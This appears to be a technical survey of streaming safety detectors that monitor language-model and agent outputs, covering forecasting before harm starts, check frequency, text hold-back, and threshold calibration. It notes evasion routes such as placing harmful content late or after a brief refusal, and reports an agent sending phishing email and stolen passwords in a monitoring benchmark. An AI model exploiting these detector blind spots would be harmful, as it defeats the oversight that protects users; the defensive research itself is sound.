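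Those who want detectors to flag only harm that has already appeared reply that many openings could lead to either a safe or a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping there would sometimes cut off a legitimate explanation. The provider also could not point to any sentence that broke its rules, so the decision would be hard to explain to a user or check afterwards.

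Neither timing study can show what an early alarm means, because both used only unsafe answers. An alarm before the onset could be a good forecast, a reaction to the prompt or a lucky guess, and researchers can't distinguish these using only answers that turn out unsafe. They also need to know how often the detector raises an alarm on safe answers with the same prompt or the same opening. The HaloGuard pairs allow this comparison for answers with the same prompt. On those pairs, the base version's early alarms were bad forecasts, because it raised nearly as many on the safe answers.

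A forecaster should take the prompt into account, because a harmful prompt makes a harmful answer more likely. But a detector can learn a relationship between prompt and answer that holds in its training data but not in use. StreamGuard's training data, for example, contained no innocent question that led to a harmful answer.

### When to stop before the onset

Whether to stop a harmless prefix depends on the chance of harm and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that harm follows this prefix, C_harm the cost of letting a harmful answer run, and C_stop the cost of stopping an answer that would have stayed safe. Continuing has an expected cost of p · C_harm, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_stop. The service should stop when

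p · C_harm > (1 − p) · C_stop,

which is the same as p > C_stop / (C_harm + C_stop). If harm is ten times as costly as a wrongful stop, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. A service should then stop an answer that has a 10% chance of turning harmful, even though nine out of ten such stops would be wrong.

| Cost of harm relative to a wrongful stop | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
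| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes an experiment with 500 prefixes that were all still harmless when the probe scored them. About 2% of continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest probe scores, compared with 8%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 43% in the five highest groups. If harm is ten times as bad as a wrongful stop, the service should stop the top four groups and let the 8% group continue. If the two are equally bad, it should stop none of the groups, and if harm is 100 times as bad, it should stop even the lowest. People who disagree about an early alarm may therefore agree about the risk and disagree only about how bad each error is.

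The estimate of p also has to fit the service. In FineHarm, 68% of answers to harmful prompts are harmful, which is above the 9% cut-off, so the rule would stop them all at the first token. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, about 53% of prompts are labelled malicious but only 3.66% of answers are harmful. Even if every harmful answer followed a malicious prompt, the chance of harm after such a prompt would be about 7%, which is below the cut-off, so the service should let the answer begin. A detector that learned its probabilities from FineHarm would stop all of these answers needlessly.

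The simple rule assumes that the service must stop now or let the whole answer through. In practice, it can continue and check again. Let h be the share of the expected harm that would still reach the user despite the later checks, and f the share of safe answers that those checks would stop by mistake. The service should then stop now only when

p · h · C_harm > (1 − p) · (1 − f) · C_stop.

Suppose later checks catch 90% of harmful answers, but only after the user has seen a tenth of the harm. Then h is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. If the checks also stop 2% of safe answers, and harm is again ten times as bad as a wrongful stop, the cut-off rises from 9% to 34%. If the service buffers text so that the user sees nothing harmful from the answers the checks catch, h falls to 0.10 and the cut-off rises to 49%. If a single sentence does all the harm and the user sees it before any alarm, h is 1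 and the cut-off returns to about 9%.

Forecasting is therefore most useful when text reaches the user immediately and a few words can cause serious harm. It is much less useful when the service can hold back a sentence or two until a reliable detector has checked them.

### Two answers with the same beginning

Even a perfect forecaster makes mistakes before the onset. Suppose two answers to the same prompt share their first 50 tokens, after which one becomes a safety guide and the other a set of instructions for an attack. At token 50, a detector that reads text has the same input in both cases, so it must give both the same score:

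s(x, y₍≤50₎) is identical for both answers.

If a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt share a prefix, a detector that has read only that prefix must either stop both or let both continue. Training the detector on more data or making it larger does not help, because the answers do not differ yet. A probe has the same limit, since the activations it reads also depend only on the prompt and prefix.

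The SingProbe team found such prefixes in its own data and selected 16 for which three to five of eight continuations were unsafe. Stopping the answer at one of these prefixes would also have cut off three to five safe continuations, while letting it run would have allowed the unsafe ones.

Reading a little further helped. The team generated 24 different 64-token pieces from each prefix, scored each piece at its end and sampled eight continuations of each. About 76% of these continuations were unsafe, more than the first eight samples had suggested. When the team discarded the half of the pieces with the highest scores, the share fell to 53% among the rest, so nearly all continuations of the discarded pieces were unsafe. Some of those pieces may already have contained harmful text, so the result may combine forecasting with ordinary detection. Either way, a detector that read only the shared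 prefix could not have told the pieces apart.

This limit matters most for answers that turn unsafe late. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer starts giving instructions for making a poison several paragraphs in. Suppose 1,000 answers share the harmless opening and 20 of them later take this turn. Stopping them all at the opening would prevent 20 harmful answers but wrongly stop 980 harmless ones. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a wrongful stop, preventing 20 of them justifies at most 200 wrongful stops, so the right decision is to let the answers continue.

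A good detector will flag few answers that turn harmful late until the harm begins or the text starts to point towards it. Flagging many harmful answers early on a test set where most are harmful from the first sentence does not predict how well the detector will handle late harm. The useful measures for late harm are the detection delay and the false-alarm rate on safe answers with similar openings.

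An attacker can deliberately make harmful content appear late in an answer. An earlier version of HaloGuard missed harmful answers that began with a single sentence of refusal, so the team trained the detector on answers that refuse and then comply. The earlier version could also miss harmful content placed after a long harmless passage if the answer was too long to read in one piece. HaloGuard now scores the beginning and end of a long answer separately, covering about 4,000 tokens in total.

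## How do deadlines and the number of checks limit what is caught?

A detector can eventually flag 95% of unsafe answers but flag half of them too late to prevent harm. Whether it flags an answer in time depends on where in the answer the harm begins, how often the detector checks, and how much evidence the alarm rule requires.

### Coverage by a deadline

Coverage by token *d* is the share of unsafe answers on which the alarm comes at token *d* or earlier:

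C(d) = P(first alarm ≤ d | the answer is unsafe).

Two detectors should have the same false-alarm rate when researchers compare them this way, because lowering a threshold can raise coverage at every *d*.

Coverage never falls as the deadline *d* increases, because an alarm raised by token 50 has also been raised by token 100. For a detector that checks every token, the coverage curve usually rises early and levels off at the detector's overall coverage. For a full-output detector, the curve stays at zero until the shortest unsafe answers end. In the table of ten invented answers, the prefix-only detector reaches 40% by token 30, 60% by token 60 and 80% by token 200. A perfect full-output detector would catch nothing before token 100, then reach 60% by token 200 and 100% at token 400. The two curves cross, so which detector catches more depends on the deadline.

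Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three detectors in *Run One, Get Two*. Their own detector, ToRA, adds small sets of extra weights to the generating model's upper layers so that those layers can also judge safety. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of 1,703 safe answers, then ran the detectors token by token on the 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's timing test. Delays are measured from the start of the first unsafe sentence.

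| Detector | Caught at 5% false alarms | Median delay (tokens) | Caught at 1% false alarms | Median delay (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 |

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% lowered every detector's coverage by 23 or 24 points, and the remaining alarms came later. The safe answers came from datasets ToRA had trained on, which may favour it slightly. The delays are probably shorter than they look because, as Kavumba and colleagues point out, an unsafe sentence typically begins with neutral words.

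### The ceiling for visible harm

A detector that reports only visible harm cannot correctly flag an answer before its onset, so its coverage has a ceiling:

C(d) ≤ P(onset ≤ d | the answer is unsafe).

If 30% of unsafe answers turn harmful only after token 100, even a perfect detector can catch at most 70% of them by that point. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless openings could reach 71.5%, because it would also stop some of the late answers by chance.

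Infrequent checks limit how much harm a detector can catch by a deadline. Suppose a detector checks every 25 tokens, and the model writes ten more tokens while each check runs. If the deadline is token 100, the check at token 100 finishes too late, at token 110, so the last check that finishes in time is the one at token 75. The detector therefore cannot catch harm that begins between tokens 76 and 100 by the deadline.

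A detector can substantially exceed this ceiling only by forecasting unsafe output. In the table of invented answers, only C has turned unsafe by token 30, so the ceiling is 20%. The detector's coverage is already 40% at that point, because its alarm on B comes 20 tokens before B turns unsafe.

The ceiling hardly matters on the Qwen team's timing test, where 91% of the answers are unsafe from the first sentence, but it seems to matter on StreamSafe. Yu and colleagues built that test set from answers that include the model's reasoning. They trained four versions of their detector, SentGuard, on Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. All four caught about 54% of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence and 90% by the end of the second. The largest version did no better than the smallest, which is a tenth of its size. This suggests that the harm in many of these answers becomes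 visible only in the second sentence. However, the four versions trained on the same labels and may all have learned to flag answers at the same point.

When a detector monitors an AI agent, its deadline is the harmful action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a detection window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to stop the passwords from being sent.

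The median window for raising the first flag is ten messages when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and two when the attack comes from a malicious instruction in a tool's output. A monitor that read only every fourth message would make no check in about half of the two-message windows. Even frequent checks did not guarantee good timing. The better monitors distinguished harmful from harmless runs well on split tasks, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 set-ups that Pramod and colleagues tested did poorly at placing the first flag inside the window.

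### When to check

The table compares four schedules for an answer of 160 tokens, the average length in the replays by Yu and colleagues. The third column gives the longest stretch of unsafe text the model can write before the next check. The last column applies to a detector that rereads the answer from the beginning at every check.

| Schedule | Checks | Unsafe tokens before the next check, at most | Tokens read in total |
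|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | 1 | 12,880 |
| Every sentence of 10 tokens | 16 | 10 | 1,360 |
| Every 32 tokens | 5 | 32 | 480 |
| Once at the end | 1 | 160 | 160 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated the third schedule by running its full-output detector on the whole text so far after every 32 tokens. This was much slower than using its streaming version, which reads each token only once.

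A check takes time even without rereading. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the delay on one graphics card running a 0.6-billion-parameter model for a single user. Running Qwen3Guard-Stream at every token added 86% to the time per token, which cut the model's speed from about 336 tokens per second to 181. SingProbe added 1.6% and ToRA 3.5%. ToRA adds little time because a model serving one user spends most of its time loading weights from memory, and the processor can use those weights for a second calculation while they are loaded. A server that answers many users at once has less idle capacity, so ToRA may slow it more.

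*ADTGuard* (2026) describes another detector that reads the generating model's activations, and reports that it adds 2.33 milliseconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter model. Checking all 1,024 tokens of an answer lengthened the request from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds (12%).

### SentGuard's sentence-by-sentence checks

Yu and colleagues argue that a single token has too little meaning to support a stable verdict. SentGuard therefore checks the prompt and the partial answer at the end of every sentence. Its "sentences" average about ten tokens because the splitting rule also ends them at commas. The rule makes no exception for decimal numbers or web addresses, and it creates few checkpoints in code or in lists without punctuation. Because the service holds text back until it passes a check, such code and lists would reach the user late.

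SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter language model that outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". Its developers trained it first on complete answers, then on both complete and partial ones. Most of the partial examples from unsafe answers ended just before or just after the first unsafe sentence.

They tested it on five sets of answers and counted "uncertain" as an alarm. The table gives the average over the five sets. Sentences are counted from the start of the answer, not from the onset, and false alarms are counted per answer.

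| Detector | Within 1 sentence | Within 2 sentences | Within 6 sentences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 80.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5% | 80.1% | 91.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, full-output | 69.7% | 77.9% | 92.6% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.8% | 73.7% | 83.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 55.0% | 69.6% | 88.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.2% | 66.3% | 90.5% | 17.8% |
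| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.9% | 58.1% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.2% | 53.6% | 78.4% | 9.0% |

SentGuard caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. However, one of the five test sets, StreamSafe, comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data. Without that set, SentGuard caught 90.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 8.1%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 77.8%, with a rate of 8.5%. This is the fairest comparison in the study because the false-alarm rates are nearly equal.

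Yu and colleagues revealed the answers to all the detectors one sentence at a time, so their test does not show that checking every sentence is better than checking every token. Much of SentGuard's advantage seems to come from training on partial answers. When trained only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of WildGuard's unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 88.7% after the full training. Yu and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from raising alarms more readily.

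The results for SentGuard also show why a deadline in tokens is more informative than one in percentages. SentGuard had read about 27% of the average unsafe answer in BeaverTails when it raised the alarm, but only 5% in WildGuard. Judging by the number of tokens saved, it had read roughly 22 or 23 tokens in both cases. The percentages differ because the WildGuard answers were about five times as long.

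### Waiting for several harmful tokens

A detector that checks every token can require more evidence before it stops an answer. The Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues counts harmful tokens and stops the answer when the count reaches *k*. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

In FineHarm, 44% of the answers are harmful, so these figures imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 15% to 1.5%. On a service with 100 harmful answers in every 100,000, moving from *k* = 1 to *k* = 10 would let through about 8 more harmful answers and stop about 13,400 fewer safe ones. Keeping *k* = 1 would be worthwhile only if one missed harmful answer were at least as bad as about 1,700 wrongful stops.

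A larger *k* also delays the alarm. About a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful answers carry a harmful label. If those words are spread evenly through an answer and the monitor scores every word correctly, the alarm comes after about 12 words with *k* = 4 and about 30 with *k* = 10. A harmful answer with fewer than *k* harmful tokens never triggers the alarm, so a large *k* is a poor choice where one short sentence can cause harm.

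The count never resets, so occasional errors add up in a long safe answer. Suppose the detector wrongly scores 1% of safe tokens above the threshold, at random. In a safe answer of 400 tokens, that averages four errors, and a rule with *k* = 4 would stop the answer more than half the time. The Qwen team's rule, which needs two unsafe tokens in a row, would stop it about 4% of the time. Real errors cluster around sensitive words, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

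*TRACE* (2026), which compares a new streaming detector with Kelp, found that most false alarms from both detectors on the S-Eval test set fell in the longest fifth of the safe answers. An average false-alarm rate can therefore look acceptable while users who ask for long answers often have them blocked by mistake.

### How much text to hold back

While a check runs, the model usually keeps writing. If a service shows each token immediately, the number of unsafe tokens the user can see before the stop is at most

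g + r · t,

where *g* is the number of tokens between checks, *r* is the model's speed in tokens per second, and *t* is the time one check takes.

Suppose a service checks the output every 25 tokens, its model writes 50 tokens per second, and its detector takes 0.2 seconds per check. In the worst case, the harm begins with the first token after a check. The model then writes 25 unsafe tokens before the next check starts and 10 more while it runs, so the user sees 35 unsafe tokens even though that check catches the harm. If the harm begins with the last token before a check, the user sees 11. The average is 23 if the harm is equally likely to begin at any position between checks.

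If a service shows its text 35 tokens behind the model, the user sees none of the unsafe tokens, because the display has only just reached the last safe token when the verdict arrives. The delay is mainly at the start, where the first word appears 0.7 seconds later. The text then arrives at the model's normal speed. The service can release the remaining text as soon as the last check finishes, so the complete answer is only 0.2 seconds late. An answer of 35 tokens or fewer appears all at once after its final check, as it would with a full-output detector.

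The hold-back depends on the model's speed.

| Speed (tokens per second) | Hold-back needed (tokens) | Delay before the first word |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 1.45 seconds |
| 50 | 35 | 0.70 seconds |
| 100 | 45 | 0.45 seconds |

A faster model requires holding back more tokens but makes the user wait less. Above 125 tokens per second, the model writes 25 tokens in less than 0.2 seconds, so a detector that runs one check at a time falls behind. When Yu and colleagues raised the speed of their replays to 320 tokens per second, the model finished a sentence faster than SentGuard could check the previous one, and the total delay rose from 36 milliseconds to about 100. More frequent and faster checks reduce the number of tokens held back. With 10 tokens between checks and 36 milliseconds per check, a service running at 50 tokens per second would need to hold back only 12 tokens, a delay of about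 a quarter of a second.

These hold-backs are long enough if the first check after the harm begins catches it. If that check misses the harm and the next one catches it, the model writes up to 60 unsafe tokens before it is stopped, and up to 25 of them get past a 35-token hold-back. Suppose each check has an 80% chance of catching the harm. Holding back 35 tokens then hides all the harm in 80% of unsafe answers, and holding back 60 tokens hides it in 96% if the checks fail independently. The 96% figure is optimistic because successive checks read mostly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

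### Spending a limited number of checks

When an accurate detector takes too much compute to run at every opportunity, the service has to decide when to use it. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, using a model that generates video in short chunks and shows each one immediately. A standard stream lasts about five seconds and has 81 frames in seven chunks. Their accurate detector is a language model that can read video. They also trained a small guard that needs little compute and scores every chunk from the generating model's activations.

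The table compares several ways of choosing which chunks the accurate detector should read. The exposure column gives the average number of harmful frames that viewers saw in the 374 streams with unsafe prompts. The other columns show how many frames the accurate detector read per stream.

| Chunks checked | Frames read, harmless prompts | Frames read, unsafe prompts | Exposure (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
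| None | 0 | 0 | 46.25 |
| Random | 4.8 | 4.3 | 37.20 |
| Random, larger budget | 40.3 | 21.4 | 7.69 |
| The first | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.40 |
| The first three | 32.8 | 20.7 | 4.51 |
| Those the cheap guard flags | 5.3 | 21.7 | 2.35 |
| Every chunk | 80.1 | 32.6 | 0.91 |

When the lightweight guard chose which chunks to check, the accurate detector read a fifteenth as many frames of harmless streams as it did when it checked everything, and viewers saw only 1.44 more harmful frames. Cao and colleagues compare this with random checks at the same budget, which left 37.20 harmful frames. They match the budgets on harmless streams, which is reasonable because those make up most of a real service's traffic. On unsafe streams, however, the guard called the detector on about five times as many frames as the random schedule did. When random checks covered about as many frames of unsafe streams (21.4)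 as the guard's checks did, they left 7.69 harmful frames. The guard's choices left less than a third of that, so the gain comes both from checking suspicious streams more and from choosing better moments within them.

Checking only the opening gives good average results but works poorly when harm appears late. Under this schedule, viewers saw 3.16 harmful frames when the violence began immediately and 32.34 when it came later. When the guard chose the timing of the checks, viewers saw 1.04 and 3.71. For the same reason, a text service that checked only the first few sentences could do very well on the usual test sets but miss most answers that turn harmful late.

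Selective checks also reduce the wait, because the service needs to hold back only the chunks that the lightweight guard flags, for 0.32 seconds each. Harmless streams had an average of 0.44 flagged chunks, which added an average of 0.14 seconds per stream.

Cao and colleagues also tried summing the guard's scores across chunks, which resembles waiting for several harmful tokens. When the guard stopped streams on its own and could interrupt only 1% of harmless ones, summing reduced exposure from 18.82 to 11.61 frames. It did not help when the accurate detector confirmed each alarm. A false alarm from the guard then led only to one extra check, so the threshold could be low enough for the first harmful chunk to reach it.

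The video language model helped to define which chunks counted as harmful, which favours every method that uses it. The methods ranked in the same order when people judged 70 complete streams. In their judgment, an average of 48.6 frames came after harm began with no defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with checks chosen by the guard and 1.2 with checks on every chunk.

The savings depend on the lightweight guard detecting the harm. In another test, the request changed from a harmless scene to a harmful one partway through the stream. Exposure was 6.63 frames when the guard selected which chunks the accurate detector checked, 9.66 when the chunks were selected at random, and 1.48 when the detector checked every chunk. Cao and colleagues explain that the generating model's stored computations still reflected the harmless opening after the picture had changed, so the guard responded too weakly.

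## How should the alarm threshold be set when a response is checked many times?

A threshold that stops 1% of safe answers when the detector checks each answer once will usually stop more when the detector checks twenty times, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Frequent checks reduce the harmful text a user can see before the stop, so a provider that wants them has to account for the number of checks when it sets the threshold.

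### How false alarms accumulate

Let p be the probability that one check raises a false alarm on a safe answer, and n the number of checks. If the checks err independently, the probability that at least one of them raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a detector checks a harmless response twenty times, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If a single alarm stops the response, nearly one in five users with a harmless question would lose the answer.

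Successive checks read mostly the same text, so their errors are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an audit of probe-based alarms, gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If each of n checks has a false-alarm rate of p, the false-alarm rate per answer lies between p and n · p. It equals p if every check errs on the same answers, for example because a word in the first sentence triggers all of them, and n · p if no safe answer triggers more than one alarm.

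| Checks | 1% per check, if independent | 1% per check, possible range | 5% per check, if independent | 5% per check, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1–5% | 22.6% | 5–25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1–10% | 40.1% | 5–50% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1–20% | 64.2% | 5–100% |

The ranges are wide, so a provider that knows only the error rate per check can't work out how many users will have a safe answer blocked, even if it measures that rate more precisely.

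Dividing the target false-alarm rate by the number of checks is a crude solution. If each of twenty checks wrongly flags 0.05% of safe answers, the detector stops at most 1% of safe answers. But if all the checks flag the same safe answers, the detector stops only 0.05% of them. The threshold is then much stricter than the provider needed, and the detector misses more unsafe answers. The provider would also need to know the number of checks in advance, which depends on the length of the answer.

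### A monitor that flagged most of the sound solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested language models as monitors of another model's reasoning. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and identified the first false step, if any, in each. In one test, eight monitors saw each solution one step at a time and judged whether the newest step introduced an error. A solution counted as flagged if any of its steps was flagged.

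DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. If an error-free solution has ten steps and the monitor errs independently on each, these rates correspond to false alarms on about 16% and 0.3% of steps, respectively. A monitor that correctly passes 84% of steps would therefore still interrupt most error-free solutions of that length.

Repetition only partly explains the 82%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 92% of the sound solutions when it read each completed solution once, so it was already a poor monitor without repeated checks. Across all eight monitors, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) fell only from 0.637 to 0.614 in the stepwise test. Yeadon and colleagues point out that the monitors also could not see the later steps in this test, so it does not isolate the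 effect of accumulation.

### Using each answer's most suspicious score

A detector with a plain threshold stops an answer when any score reaches the threshold, so the provider can set the threshold from the highest scores of safe answers. In a step called calibration, the provider runs the detector on a collection of safe answers, using the same checking schedule as in service, and keeps only the highest score from each. The table shows five invented safe answers.

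| Safe answer | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| L | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| M | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| N | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| O | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, each check flags one answer in five, but together the checks stop four of the five. To stop only one in five, the provider has to use the last column to choose a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. The highest scores already reflect the dependence between checks and the varying lengths of answers, so neither needs a separate correction. However, the higher threshold lets through an unsafe answer whose score peaks at 0.7 and delays the alarm for one whose score climbs slowly.

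*ReAP* (2026), a study of failure alarms for robots, shows the same trade-off. Setting a separate threshold for each moment of a run generally gave earlier alarms but often lower accuracy, because a successful run counts as a false alarm if it crosses any of those thresholds. The study also tested a method that measures how far each successful run's scores stray from the usual level at each moment, relative to the usual spread, and sets the threshold from the run's largest deviation. This method gave later alarms but the best overall results. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns that an AI agent's run is about to fail, also sets its threshold from each successful run's highest score.

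The alarm threshold needs calibration even when the checker's probabilities are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, applied here to 100,000 tasks attempted by an agent. A checker correctly gives 99,000 of the tasks a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and the agent succeeds on 495 tasks in the first group and 500 in the second. A rule that rejects any task with less than a 1% chance of success would reject 495 of the 995 successes, or about half, although the threshold might suggest that it would reject at most 1% of them.

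Calibration also changes the effect of requiring several flagged tokens in a row before an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares rules that require 1, 16 or 64 such tokens, and recalibrates the threshold for each rule to give 5% false alarms. Isolated errors don't trigger alarms under the longer rules, so the threshold can be lower and the detector flags more tokens. The first alarm still does not come earlier, because the detector has to wait for the full run of flagged tokens.

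### How many safe answers may the detector flag?

The calibration answers are only a sample, so a threshold that flags 5% of them may flag more in use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply two methods that allow for this. Their detector gives a score sₜ for how safe the text looks at check t, so low scores are the suspicious ones. The stopping rule uses one threshold λ throughout:

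alarm at the first check t where sₜ < λ.

The false-alarm risk is the probability that a safe answer triggers an alarm on at least one check. Raising λ can only increase that risk, so the provider looks for the highest λ that keeps it within the target ε.

The simpler method is conformal risk control, which keeps the average risk at or below ε. For n safe calibration answers, of which a share R̂ would trigger an alarm, it requires

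n/(n + 1) · R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

If k of the n safe answers would trigger an alarm, then R̂ = k/n and the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. The added 1 counts the next answer as if the detector would flag it. With 199 safe answers and a target of 5%, the condition is (k + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the detector may flag at most nine of them.

Each of the 199 answers has a lowest safety score, and λ is set at the tenth lowest of these, so exactly nine fall below it. If the next safe answer comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%.

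This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. If scores never tie, the true false-alarm rate with 199 answers is above 5% for about 46% of such sets and above about 7.8% for one set in twenty. A provider that calibrates once and then serves millions of users may want more certainty.

The stricter method calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and chooses the highest λ that keeps this bound at or below the target ε. The true rate then exceeds the target for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. With 199 calibration answers, a 5% target and δ = 5%, this bound allows the detector to flag three answers instead of nine. An exact binomial calculation allows four. The provider can be more confident in the false-alarm rate, but the detector catches fewer unsafe answers.

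The same methods can limit missed detections instead. The provider calibrates on unsafe answers and chooses the lowest λ that misses few enough of them, but this does not control the false-alarm rate. When Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematical solutions, the share of missed errors stayed within the target, but strict targets caused many false alarms. A single threshold cannot guarantee every pair of error rates a provider might choose, because the detector may not separate safe answers from unsafe ones well enough.

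### Letting evidence build up

A single threshold reacts to one score at a time. Sadhuka and colleagues designed e-valuator to use the whole sequence of scores so far. They developed it for agents that solve problems in several steps and tested it on wrong answers, naming unsafe behaviour as a later use. In terms of unsafe answers, the method calculates the evidence ratio

Mₜ = p(scores up to check t, if unsafe) / p(scores up to check t, if safe).

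Suppose a detector gives a high score at 40% of checks on unsafe answers and 10% of checks on safe ones, and each check is independent of the others. The ratio starts at 1. Each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the scores are low, high, high, low, high, the ratio becomes 0.67, 2.67, 10.67, 7.11 and 28.4 in turn.

On a safe answer, a high score quadruples the ratio 10% of the time and a low score cuts it by a third 90% of the time. Since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, the ratio stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and plays fair games has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. To limit false alarms to 5% of safe answers, the detector raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, which happens at the fifth check in the example. This limit holds for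 any number of checks, and the provider can set the threshold without calibration. A rule that stopped the answer at the first high score would fire at the second check, but it would also stop 41% of safe answers within five checks.

The guarantee is exact only if the provider knows how likely each sequence of scores is, which in practice it has to estimate. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step. From the scores so far, it estimates the probability g that the run will succeed. If a share π of all runs succeed, the estimated ratio is

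Mₜ = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π).

If 80% of runs succeed and g has fallen to 20%, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, which is still below 20. Errors in g can break the fair-game property, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

The main version of Sadhuka and colleagues' method therefore treats the estimated ratio as one more score and calibrates its threshold on the highest value in each successful run. This restores the guarantee, except for a small probability δ that the calibration set is misleading. It needs more data than a simple threshold, because the provider must train the classifiers on both successful and unsuccessful runs and hold out some data to set the threshold. For an overall target of 5%, they would allow 4.5% for false alarms and 0.5% for a misleading calibration set, which requires at least 116 successful runs for the threshold alone. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity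 and never raises an alarm.

In the e-valuator paper's own tests, on six sets of mathematical and factual questions, this version generally caught more failures than a simple calibrated threshold. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, it caught 78% of failures at a target of 40% false alarms, compared with 36% for the simple threshold. It also needed fewer steps, averaging 3.2 compared with 4.3. However, its actual false-alarm rate was 31%, compared with 12% for the simple threshold, so part of the difference in failures caught comes from e-valuator using more of the permitted false alarms. A simple threshold can produce fewer false alarms than its target allows when many runs share the same score, because the provider must flag all of them or none, but the published results do not establish that this happened here.

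### The two approaches compared

Schirmer and colleagues compared four alarm rules, using the same scores and calibration data for each. Two were their own simple thresholds, one with the average guarantee and one with the stricter guarantee. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with the fixed limit of 1/α and one with a calibrated limit.

They ran the rules on three kinds of text. On FineHarm, the 1.5-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor scored each answer token by token. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried over several turns to get harmful replies from a model, Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. On math problems, a model trained to judge reasoning scored each step of solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. Only FineHarm therefore tests alarms within an unfinished answer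 to a single prompt about harmful content.

For mathematics, coverage is the share of incorrect solutions that the rule flags.

| Test | False alarms | Coverage | Alarm position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | Within the target for all four rules | Close to 100%, highest with the simple thresholds | Earlier with the simple thresholds |
| Red-teaming conversations | Within the target for all four rules | Below 80%, highest with the calibrated e-valuator | Earlier with the simple thresholds |
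| Mathematics | Within the target, except for the fixed-limit e-valuator on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10% | The strict threshold and the calibrated e-valuator did about equally well; the fixed-limit e-valuator was highest at low targets | About halfway with the simple thresholds, much later with e-valuator |

The fixed-limit e-valuator achieved high coverage on mathematics partly because it exceeded its false-alarm target. Sadhuka and colleagues had described this weakness. The limit of 1/α keeps false alarms within the target only when the ratio is accurate. On the red-teaming conversations, the calibrated e-valuator caught more than the simple thresholds did without exceeding the target.

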